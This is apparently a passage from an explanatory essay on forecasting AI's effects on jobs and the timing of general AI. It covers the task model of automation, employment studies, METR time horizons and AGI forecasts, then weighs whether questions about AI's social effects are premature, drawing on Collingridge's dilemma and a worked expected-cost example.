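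Middle-skill jobs in offices, sales and factories later shrank as a share of employment, while the shares of low-paid and high-paid jobs grew. Autor (2014) reports in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that middle-skill jobs fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. The task model explains the growth in low-paid jobs as well as high-paid ones, because cleaning a room or caring for a patient is also hard to reduce to rules. But Autor accepts that trade, weaker unions and other changes also affected jobs and wages.

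### Abstract tasks and abstract reasoning

By 2014, Autor was using the word "abstract" for tasks that require problem-solving, intuition, creativity and persuasion, which are typical of professional and managerial jobs. This is a different idea from abstract reasoning, and some examples show how far apart the two can be:

| Activity | Type of task in the model | Abstract reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|
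| Working out a payroll | Routine | Applying a known rule |
| Writing a persuasive paragraph | Abstract | Perhaps not much |
| Developing a hypothesis | Abstract | Usually a good deal |
| Driving through city traffic | Manual, nonroutine | Very little |

Autor even describes formal high-level reasoning as straightforward to computerise. People invented logic and arithmetic as explicit sets of rules, so programmers can copy the rules into a machine. Common sense and physical skill evolved, and nobody has the instructions. Readers who hear that computers complement "abstract" work could easily conclude that economists expected machines to be bad at abstract reasoning. In fact they expected programmers to be unable to write down the rules for certain jobs:

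1. A computer can do a task only if a programmer can spell out how to do it.
2. Nobody can spell out how to do tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge people have but can't put into words.
3. Therefore computers can't do those tasks.

Premise 1 resembles Lovelace's objection and is likewise false for systems that learn. Autor and colleagues limited their claim to the technology of the time. They wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development.

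### Why the task model underestimated machines

*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018) lists predictions that had already gone wrong. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) classified driving, legal writing and medical diagnosis as tasks that computers could not readily do. A basic driverless car appeared two years later, followed by software that could draft legal documents and diagnose some illnesses. In 2013 Autor and Dorn said the same about taking orders and waiting at tables. That year, two restaurant chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets for customers to order and pay.

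The list is a little unfair, because a machine can take over part of a job, or do the job in a simplified setting, without having the abilities a person would use. A tablet takes a diner's order but doesn't bring the food, and a program that classifies photographs of skin does only part of a dermatologist's job. The 2003 paper itself noted that cash machines had replaced much of what bank tellers did, though they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation.

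Economists disagreed about why the predictions failed. Autor thought machine learning gets around Polanyi's problem by inferring the rules people unknowingly follow. Susskind replied that learning systems often find quite different rules. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, won one game with a move that players had long considered terrible. A later version learned by playing against itself for three days, without using any human games.

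The difference matters for forecasting because machines that could only recover human rules would need records of people doing each task well, and would have trouble with work that few people do or that nobody has recorded. A machine that finds its own rules doesn't need such records, but it does need a way to tell good rules from bad ones. In Go, the result of the game provides this. An office that wants better customer letters has no equally clear signal, so Go, Susskind's best example, is weaker evidence about that kind of work. In the puzzle studies, models sometimes found the rule a person would find and sometimes found one that no person had in mind.

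Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that some set of rules exists by which a machine could do the task, whether or not people use those rules. This corrects the mistake, but the new term is harder for forecasters to apply. To judge whether a task was routine, they could ask a worker whether she was able to explain her job. They had hoped to avoid the question of what machines can learn, but they have to answer it to find out whether a task is routinisable.

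In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne had tried to answer the question by naming the abilities that machines lacked. They estimated the chance of computerisation for 702 occupations and concluded that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk. This figure described what computers might become able to do, not what employers would choose to do, though many people took it as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* list the obstacles to computerisation as social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation, so a job that relied heavily on these was relatively safe.

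The three obstacles don't include abstract reasoning by name, but its most demanding form, arriving at a new concept, would come under creativity. In a passage Dawson quotes in *As more jobs are automated*, Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation in jobs such as office support and sales, then a slowdown. They expected a second wave only when engineers overcame the obstacles related to creative and social intelligence. AI has since produced original proofs while robot-control models were still failing at a puzzle with four blocks, so at least some creative work has proved easier for machines than some handling of objects. Forecasters who now name a different obstacle should be fairly cautious about predicting how long it will last.

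### What employment and adoption data can show

Even a correct list of what machines can do isn't enough to predict what will happen to jobs. Autor gives the example of a building site, where cranes and excavators replaced much human effort but made the remaining workers more valuable. He argues that workers are more likely to gain if they can do the work the machine doesn't, if customers want more of the product as it gets cheaper, and if not too many new workers arrive to compete for the same jobs.

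Autor also mentions a model in which one failed step ruins the product. Suppose a good report needs both a correct calculation from a machine and sound judgment from a person. If the machine is right half the time, improving the person's reliability from 80 to 90 per cent raises the share of good reports by 5 percentage points. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds almost 10. Better machine reasoning can therefore make human judgment more valuable, until the machine supplies the judgment as well.

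Early studies of LLMs found different effects in different settings. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that from late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such relative decline. One explanation, which fits the task model well, is that beginners mostly offer what they learned from books, which LLMs are also trained on, while experienced workers have tacit knowledge.

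But interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which controls for anything that affected a whole firm equally. This comparison can't fully exclude causes that affected junior programmers most, such as a firm postponing new projects. Also, an occupation counts as "exposed" if AI could help with its tasks, whether or not anybody used AI to replace a worker.

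In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Many of the workers used chatbots and saved around 3 per cent of their time on average, but their pay and hours hardly changed. Denmark has different employers and labour laws from the United States, and the study covered all ages, so the two results can both be right. Both also concern models much weaker than those of 2026. They are better evidence of how quickly firms respond to a new tool than of what a better reasoner would do.

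### AGI forecasts and what they assume about generalisation

Forecasts of general AI vary partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The table sets out four views from 2026.

| Forecaster | What AGI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | He leaves this to users | Already reached, in his personal opinion |
| François Chollet | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently (ARC Prize's definition) | Sooner than he had expected |
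| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Everything the human mind can do, including inventing a new theory of physics | Five to ten years (January), then around 2030, give or take a year (mid-2026) |
| Gary Marcus | The same as Hassabis | Not this decade |

Brockman gave his opinion at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI more specifically, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of work tasks, and the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets the charter's standard, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026.

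A related test gives some reason for doubt. On GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, Astra lost about 80 points, apparently compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The test uses Elo ratings, in which a competitor 80 points behind can expect to win about 39 per cent of the time. Astra therefore apparently got worse at this sample of office work while its score on unfamiliar games rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. This is only one test of work, but someone who defines AGI by economic output should give it at least as much weight as the games.

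In response to those games, Chollet said that progress had been "twice as fast" as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward. Pixel Magazine, which took the story from The Decoder, does not give a new year for the forecast. If he had expected AGI in eight years, for example, doubling the pace would reduce that to four, but only if the faster pace lasted and the remaining problems were like the ones already solved.

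Chollet's assumption about generalisation is clear from an older comparison, reported by The Decoder, in which he likened skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. On this view, a model could master thousands of jobs by practising each of them and still be no closer to AGI, whereas learning an unfamiliar game quickly would be progress towards it. His revision is therefore only as strong as the evidence that ARC-AGI-3's games were unfamiliar to Astra. It is somewhat more persuasive because he used to be a harsh critic of LLMs. In an interview reprinted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years by drawing the field's attention to LLMs.

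People can predict that AGI will arrive sooner without claiming that it already has. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there may never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) presents Hassabis's two forecasts as a contradiction. They are closer than Marcus suggests, since the January 2026 forecast of five to ten years begins in 2031, the year the later forecast's range ends. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition of general AI, which requires a breakthrough conjecture rather than a proof of someone else's, art in a new genre, and physical skill. In January, Hassabis said that AI was "nowhere near" this, however many Erdős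 problems it solved.

By that standard, inferring rules from a few examples isn't nearly enough, because AGI must also form important new concepts. A system that could do the work of most accountants but not that of Einstein would fail, so AI could cause a lot of disruption before it counts as AGI. Hassabis spoke before OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and its October manuscripts, though mathematicians mostly describe these as solutions rather than new theories.

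Marcus and Yann LeCun think that LLMs lack a proper world model and that developers will need to build something different, so they would give little weight to rising LLM scores. Chollet treats passing a sufficiently unfamiliar test as evidence of progress, whatever kind of system does it. Much of the disagreement about when general AI will arrive is about whether ability on one set of unfamiliar tasks carries over to the next.

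### Forecasting from time horizons

A forecaster can also try to avoid the question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A simple version of the curve they fitted is:

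chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ time horizon)

For a model with a horizon of four hours, this gives 80 per cent on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task. (METR also estimates how steep the curve is for each model.) The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. To extend the trend, a forecaster uses:

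future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ months per doubling)

Small differences in the estimated trend soon make a large difference to the forecast. If the starting point is four hours, a doubling time of six months gives 64 hours after two years, or more than a working week and a half. A doubling time of four months gives 256 hours, or more than six working weeks.

Forecasters who extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete don't have to decide whether the systems reason. If systems that merely recombine patterns can do a day's work this year and a week's work next year, an employer may not care how. But the method assumes that the tasks people will want done resemble those that METR measured, and this assumption could fail if unfamiliar tasks differ in kind, not just in length. Copying out a thousand addresses takes all day but requires no new idea, whereas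 an expert might take a minute to see that a geometry problem is really about number theory, or might never see it.

Suppose 80 per cent of the tasks in a job resemble something in a model's training, and the model makes no progress on the other 20 per cent. Its overall success rate could climb steadily from 10 to 80 per cent and then stop. Until then, the graph would look much like that of a model that eventually reaches 100 per cent, so the forecaster couldn't tell from a good record of past predictions that progress was about to stop.

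Kwa and colleagues partly checked for this by rating how messy their tasks were, for instance whether the situation changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on tidier ones, which is moderately good evidence against an early stall. However, even the messiest tasks were much tidier than most office work. Plotting separate trends for familiar and unfamiliar tasks would give clearer evidence. If the two trends rose at similar rates, the dispute about reasoning would matter much less to a forecaster.

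The games in ARC-AGI-3 can't fill this gap by themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers warned that such closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. A model that plays every game well could still fail at a job if the rules change halfway through or a customer changes her mind.

### Adoption as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasters pay too much attention to ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, which takes longer. They expect the main economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations,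 when owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

On this view, whether a model reasons abstractly has only a modest effect on the forecast for the next few years. A hospital that bought a perfect reasoner tomorrow would still have to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The Danish results fit this view, since people had adopted the tool while their workplaces had barely changed. Price also slows adoption. Astra needs fewer steps than Sol, but OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for the same amount of text with Astra, so a task costs about 75 per cent more, according to Pixel Magazine.

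The comparison with electricity is weakest on the point most relevant to this dispute, because an electric motor couldn't work out how to rearrange the factory. An AI system that could learn an unfamiliar firm's software and unwritten rules from a few examples, as a new employee does, would remove some of the work that makes adoption slow. One that handled only familiar cases would need engineers to set it up in every firm. The pace of adoption therefore depends partly on what the system can do. But greater ability wouldn't settle questions of licensing or liability, and people may reasonably want years of evidence before they trust a machine to care for patients.

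### If AI automates AI research

Ability could matter far more if AI systems took over improving AI. An AI company could use such a system in its own research at once, without having to persuade hospitals to adopt it, and any improvement might help produce the next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described such a sequence in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The group estimated when this would happen partly by extrapolating METR's horizons, so its dates depend on the same assumption about unfamiliar tasks.

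How much automation would speed up research depends on what it leaves to people:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share automated ÷ speed gain)

Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster than people.

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Moving from 90 to 100 per cent nearly doubles the overall speed. If the last tenth consists of choosing what to investigate and recognising which results are important, the forecast depends heavily on whether machines can form useful new ideas. The AI agents that spent six days on their own research projects kept pursuing weak hypotheses, which suggests that this part is difficult. Coding, by contrast, gives models plenty of practice and quick feedback, so they might become superhuman coders well before they become good judges of research.

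Computing may limit AI research as well as the number of researchers. Experiments need chips and electricity, so even if a model proposed ten times as many experiments, running them would still depend on the available computers. New ideas might also become harder to find as the easy ones ran out. But better research judgment could make each experiment more useful, so automated research could still matter even if computing is limited.

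Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and reply that the resulting models would still have to get past the same hospitals, courts and regulators. Both accounts might be right about different places, with software firms changing within months while hospitals take decades. But the two accounts differ on what should happen inside AI companies as AI does more of the research. If automation is decisive, models should improve faster for a given number of staff and chips. If ideas or experiments are the bottleneck, the companies could automate most of their coding and still improve their models at about the same rate as before.

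## Whether questions about AI's social effects are premature

People have been forecasting AI's effects on work for decades without agreeing on whether machines can reason. Some critics think this is the wrong order, and that questions about society should wait. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will have large social effects only if machines can think abstractly.
2. Today's machines can't.
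3. Nobody knows when they will, or how.
4. Nobody can usefully answer questions about an unknown technology, and asking them takes attention away from other problems.
5. Therefore questions about AI's large social effects are premature.

Hardly anyone has defended the whole argument in this form. Its best-known supporters were mostly talking about machines that outsmart people or turn against them, and at least one was quite worried about jobs.

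### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted version of the argument that these questions are premature comes from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with preventing overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars one day and overcrowd it, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that no one has landed on Mars yet.

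Ng had a technical reason for thinking that human-level AI was far away. Translation software had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world, yet it translated much worse than people who had seen a small fraction of them. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas.

Ng didn't think the same about jobs. He told Splinter that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2017 he complained that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). His comparison with Mars is therefore an argument for discussing social effects such as job displacement now.

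In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen. Etzioni took this to mean that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

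The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) offered a more philosophical reason for waiting. If a future technology is far enough from anything we understand, he argued, we don't know its limits, so nobody can refute claims about it. If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, but he wouldn't know that it needed recharging, and he might ask whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people who fear AGI are in much the same position.

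Unlike Ng, Brooks also scorned forecasts about jobs. He called it ludicrous to predict that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, when no robots were doing that work.

An AAAI panel of 2008–09, whose members included Ng and Etzioni, may seem to have made an early official version of the argument. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One of the panel's groups wanted people to focus on "actionable, shorter-term challenges" instead.

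But the panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do. It recommended work on defences against malicious software that could learn and reason about its victims, although its members knew of no such software. This makes the panel a poor authority for postponing questions about a technology until it exists.

### Large effects without abstract thought

The claim that large effects require abstract thought is false as it stands. Brooks himself describes the Global Positioning System (GPS), which doesn't think at all. The American military built it to place bombs precisely, but it now also helps synchronise the American power grid, guides aircraft, tracks people on parole and determines which seeds farmers plant in which part of a field. Computers that only followed explicit rules also changed office work long before LLMs existed.

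Someone who thinks these questions are premature could argue that only AI's largest effects, such as automating most jobs or most scientific research, require abstract thought. This is more plausible, because both kinds of work involve many unfamiliar cases. But the argument would then apply only to questions about those effects, and not to, for example, what happens to young people's careers if chatbots do the simple tasks that used to train them.

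The narrower premise may also be false, since employers may not care how a system gets its results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argues that powerful AI systems can be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people in every area. A system that was superb at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else could still do a lot of harm.

### How long a limit lasts

Whether current AI systems can reason abstractly depends on which ability is meant. Models have worked out the rules of games that were probably unfamiliar to them and have proved new theorems, but they still make odd mistakes on altered versions of familiar problems. The premise that they cannot reason abstractly is most defensible for forming important new concepts and least defensible for inferring rules from examples.

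Evidence of what AI systems cannot do tends to go out of date. In 2017, Brooks pointed out that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into learning to program, and that systems which labelled a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Both statements were fair at the time, but any current chatbot can answer the Frisbee question, and models now write long programs that work.

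Ng may well have been right in 2015 that human-level AI needed new ideas, but we can't infer from this how long they will take to find. Two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's LLMs, and machine translation improved greatly. Further progress towards human-level AI may need other ideas that take much longer to find, or no new ideas at all.

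Expert opinion about urgency can change almost as quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the AAAI panel he co-chaired saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. A government that needed ten years to reform its schools would have had to start before the researchers agreed.

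### An unknown date is not a late date

If nobody knows when a technology will arrive, then nobody knows that it will arrive late. People often slide from one claim to the other, and Etzioni's survey shows how. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of superintelligence each year. The chance that it arrives within n years is then:

chance within n years = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance reaches 50 per cent only after about 34 years, so this researcher could tick "more than 25 years". But the chance is 18 per cent within 10 years and 40 per cent within 25. Etzioni asked for a single date, so his results can't distinguish this researcher from one who is certain that nothing will happen before 2100.

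Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, was among those who chose "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni had misconstrued Russell's answer, and pointed out that the survey had no questions about threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier surveyed the most cited AI researchers about such threats, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

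Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore catastrophic climate change if it were more than 25 years away. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME retells it, Russell imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an automatic out-of-office reply. The story is effective, but the aliens in it are definitely coming, and the case is harder if they might not come at all.

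Dafoe and Russell also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a confident expert can be wrong about timing, but not that such experts usually are, because people tend to forget the scientists who dismissed something that never arrived.

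Since 2018, Brooks has published dated predictions about robots, cars and space travel, which he reviewed in mid-2026. He now thinks that several predictions that seemed gloomy in 2018 were too optimistic. For instance, nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can help an elderly person out of bed. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that he had expected driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

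Machines that deal with stairs, clutter and traffic have mostly arrived later than their makers promised, while LLMs have mastered some intellectual tasks sooner than sceptics expected. A reasonable forecaster would therefore give wide ranges of dates for both physical and intellectual tasks, with an earlier range for work that consists mainly of text.

Gary Marcus, one of the clearest recent proponents of a late date for AGI, predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that it would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. Greg Brockman of OpenAI disagreed before the year was over. Even if Marcus is right, two years is short compared with the time it takes to change a tax system or train a doctor.

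### Collingridge's dilemma

The strongest part of the prematurity argument is the claim that we can't usefully answer questions about an unknown technology. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge agreed that people know little about a technology early on, but he saw that waiting causes problems too. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

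One reason is that people come to depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that they adjust their behaviour to it, and that some acquire an interest in keeping it. GPS illustrates both halves of the dilemma. Its designers in the 1970s could hardly have foreseen that it would help farmers choose seeds, but a society that navigates, farms and runs its power grid with GPS could not easily switch it off.

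Collingridge's dilemma doesn't imply that we should act early, because a rule written in ignorance may prevent something useful or miss the real danger. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can later correct. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also suggested keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when something goes wrong, and making experts less dogmatic.

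Suppose two benefits offices start using an LLM. One moves every claim to a single company's model, dismisses its clerks and throws away the old procedures. The other tries the model in one branch, keeps some experienced clerks, and stores its records in a format that other software can read. If the model turns out to reject valid claims, the second office can go back to the old system within weeks, while the first may need years. Both offices can see that the second plan is safer without knowing whether the model can reason abstractly.

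Collingridge also thought that many small units of production leave more options open than a few large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The most capable LLMs do poorly by that standard, because training one takes a very large number of specialised chips. Offices may keep their own options open while the industry becomes harder to redirect.

### Whether experience will come in time

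Brooks answered such worries by arguing that superintelligent machines wouldn't arrive in a world otherwise like ours, as they do in films. He expected less intelligent machines to come first, with annoying ones appearing long before hostile ones, so "we will have lots of experience already."

This is a good reason to expect warnings, but experience helps only if people can learn from it before conditions change again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can act much faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine did until it's too late to stop it. He imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

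Wiener didn't assume the machine could think like a person. His main example of a learning machine was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also rejected the popular form of Lovelace's objection, partly because it led people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

Brooks's own account of deployment implies that people are likely to have time to learn from experience where technology is replaced slowly. Cars and buildings last for decades, and in 2017 he saw factory computers still running software from 1990. But he noted that companies such as Facebook release new features almost hourly, because delivering one more copy of a program costs practically nothing. LLMs can be updated in the same way. A firm may take years to reorganise around a model, but the model's developer can replace it overnight for all its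 customers.

Brooks also pointed out that people lived with horses for thousands of years even though "we had not a single theorem about horses". He was replying to researchers who want to prove mathematically that AI systems share our goals, which he considers a vain hope. The comparison makes it plausible that people can manage without proofs. But people had a very long time to learn about horses, and horses' behavior changed little from one century to the next.

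### Too early, too hard or a distraction

Brooks's remark about theorems is a claim that the problem is too hard, which differs from a claim that it's too early. Commenters in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") disagreed about which claim Ng had meant. Waiting will help if a question is too early, because the missing information will turn up, but a question that's too hard will stay unanswered unless somebody works on it.

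Others object that talk about distant risks distracts people from present harms. Ng, for example, complains that talk of "evil AI" distracts from job displacement. Attention is certainly limited, and a minister who spends the afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on a hiring program that discriminates against older applicants.

But the complaint is about how to divide attention among questions, and it doesn't imply that any of them should be ignored. The AAAI panel sensibly set up separate groups for long-term concerns, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. Some work also helps with both current and long-term problems. A method for checking whether a model's explanation matches what it did would help a rejected job applicant today, and might help control a more capable system later.

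How much attention a question deserves also depends on what people do with the answer. According to the same discussion, Yann LeCun thought people should talk about the risks of human-level AI but not act on them yet. Talking takes less effort than regulating an industry, so someone who thinks it's too early for new laws can consistently support discussing now what they should contain.

### Preparing now or waiting for a warning

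Whether it's better to prepare or to wait depends on how likely the technology is to arrive, how long preparation takes, and how much people would learn by waiting. For example, in a hypothetical region, many people process insurance claims, and a new AI system might replace most of them. If the system arrives and the region is unprepared, the loss will be $100 million. A programme of retraining and income support would cost $10 million.

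If the region starts the programme now, it will have to guess which tasks the system will take over, and the programme will cut the loss only to $40 million. If it waits for a clear warning, the programme will fit the real system better and cut the loss to $10 million. Waiting also saves the cost of the programme if the system never arrives. But the warning may come too late for the region to finish preparing.

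The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

preparing now = 10 + p × 40

waiting = p × [w × (10 + 10) + (1 − w) × 100]

Here p is the chance that the system arrives, and w is the chance that the warning, if the system is coming, leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose the warning is equally likely to come at any point in the ten years before the system arrives. If preparation takes two years, w is 80 per cent, and if it takes eight years, w is 20 per cent. (To keep the sums simple, a programme that starts now is always ready in time, and the region spends nothing on a programme that would be too late.)

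| Years needed to prepare | Chance of enough warning | Waiting, if p is 50% | Preparing now, if p is 50% | Waiting, if p is 10% | Preparing now, if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 18 | 30 | 3.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 8 | 20% | 42 | 30 | 8.4 | 14 |

If the system has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the region should wait when preparation takes two years and start now when it takes eight. When preparation takes five years, both options cost the same. If the chance is only 10 per cent, waiting is better in every row, because the early programme costs $10 million and saves only $6 million on average.

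That last result depends on the size of the loss. Bengio argues that we should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously because the harm could be so large. Suppose all the losses are ten times as large, while the programme's $10 million cost and the 10 per cent chance of arrival stay the same. On average, preparing now costs $50 million, while waiting costs about $29 million if preparation takes two years, $56 million if it takes five and $82 million if it takes eight. A larger possible loss therefore makes early preparation more attractive, but waiting can still cost less if preparation is quick.

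A third option has a lower expected cost than preparing now ($30 million) or simply waiting ($42 million). With the original losses and a 50 per cent chance of arrival, suppose the region spends $2 million now on designing the programme, drafting the law and finding teachers, and that this cuts the preparation time from eight years to four. If it then waits for the warning, its expected cost is $28 million, including the $2 million. Asking questions early is often preliminary work of this kind, and it may be worthwhile even when full preparation would be premature.

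Much of the recent disagreement is about how much warning there will be. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have plenty of time between seeing what a system can do and feeling its effects, which favours waiting. There could be much less time if AI companies automate their own research, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which treats the effects of a system nobody had built as already worth studying.

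The example also assumes that people will recognise the warning. Etzioni later proposed some warning signs, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists as AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The proposal is sensible, and more useful than a survey about dates because people would know what to look for.

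But it may be hard to tell whether a warning sign has appeared. Waymo's taxis drive through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Brooks objects in his 2026 review that remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light, and that gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. People could reasonably disagree about whether such cars are fully self-driving, and so about whether the warning has come. A region that plans to wait should therefore decide in advance exactly what would count, for example a system that correctly settles 90 per cent of a sample of real claims without help.

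### Questions that don't depend on the design

A question about future AI is premature if its answer depends on how the system will work. Some questions seem premature even though their answers don't depend on this.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Can people answer it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays when an automated system makes a costly mistake? | Law and insurance | Yes |
| How long does it take to retrain a claims clerk? | Today's workers and courses | Yes |
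| If most claims work vanished within five years, could the region pay unemployment benefits? | Public finances | Yes, as a conditional |
| Which jobs will go first? | What future systems can do and what they cost | Only roughly |
| Will a future system's explanations match its reasoning? | The system's design and training | No |
| Can anyone prove that it will behave as intended? | The system's design, and new mathematics | No |

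In 2009, the AAAI panel asked who would be liable for the unforeseen behaviour of autonomous systems. It also asked how machines that appear to care about people, but have no feelings, would affect them. The panel could ask the second question without knowing about LLMs, and the question is more pressing now that millions of people talk to chatbots.

Wiener's warning about goals also remains relevant. He wrote that if we can't interrupt a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that we've given it the purpose we really want. This was good advice about the learning machines of 1960, and it applies to any machine that pursues a stated goal quickly, however it works.

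Brooks's objection about magic is still strong against detailed stories of what a superintelligence would want or invent, since we can't check them against any known limits. It is much weaker against conditional questions. Newton could not have guessed how an iPhone worked, but if told that anyone would one day be able to speak to anyone else in the world, he could have thought usefully about what this would mean for generals, merchants and spies.

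A practical test of whether a question is premature is to ask whether its answer would change if the system had a different design. The best way to inspect a model's reasoning probably would change. But a region's unemployment fund would pay the same benefits whether clerks lost their jobs to an LLM, to one of the neurosymbolic hybrids Marcus wants, or to a kind of system not yet invented.
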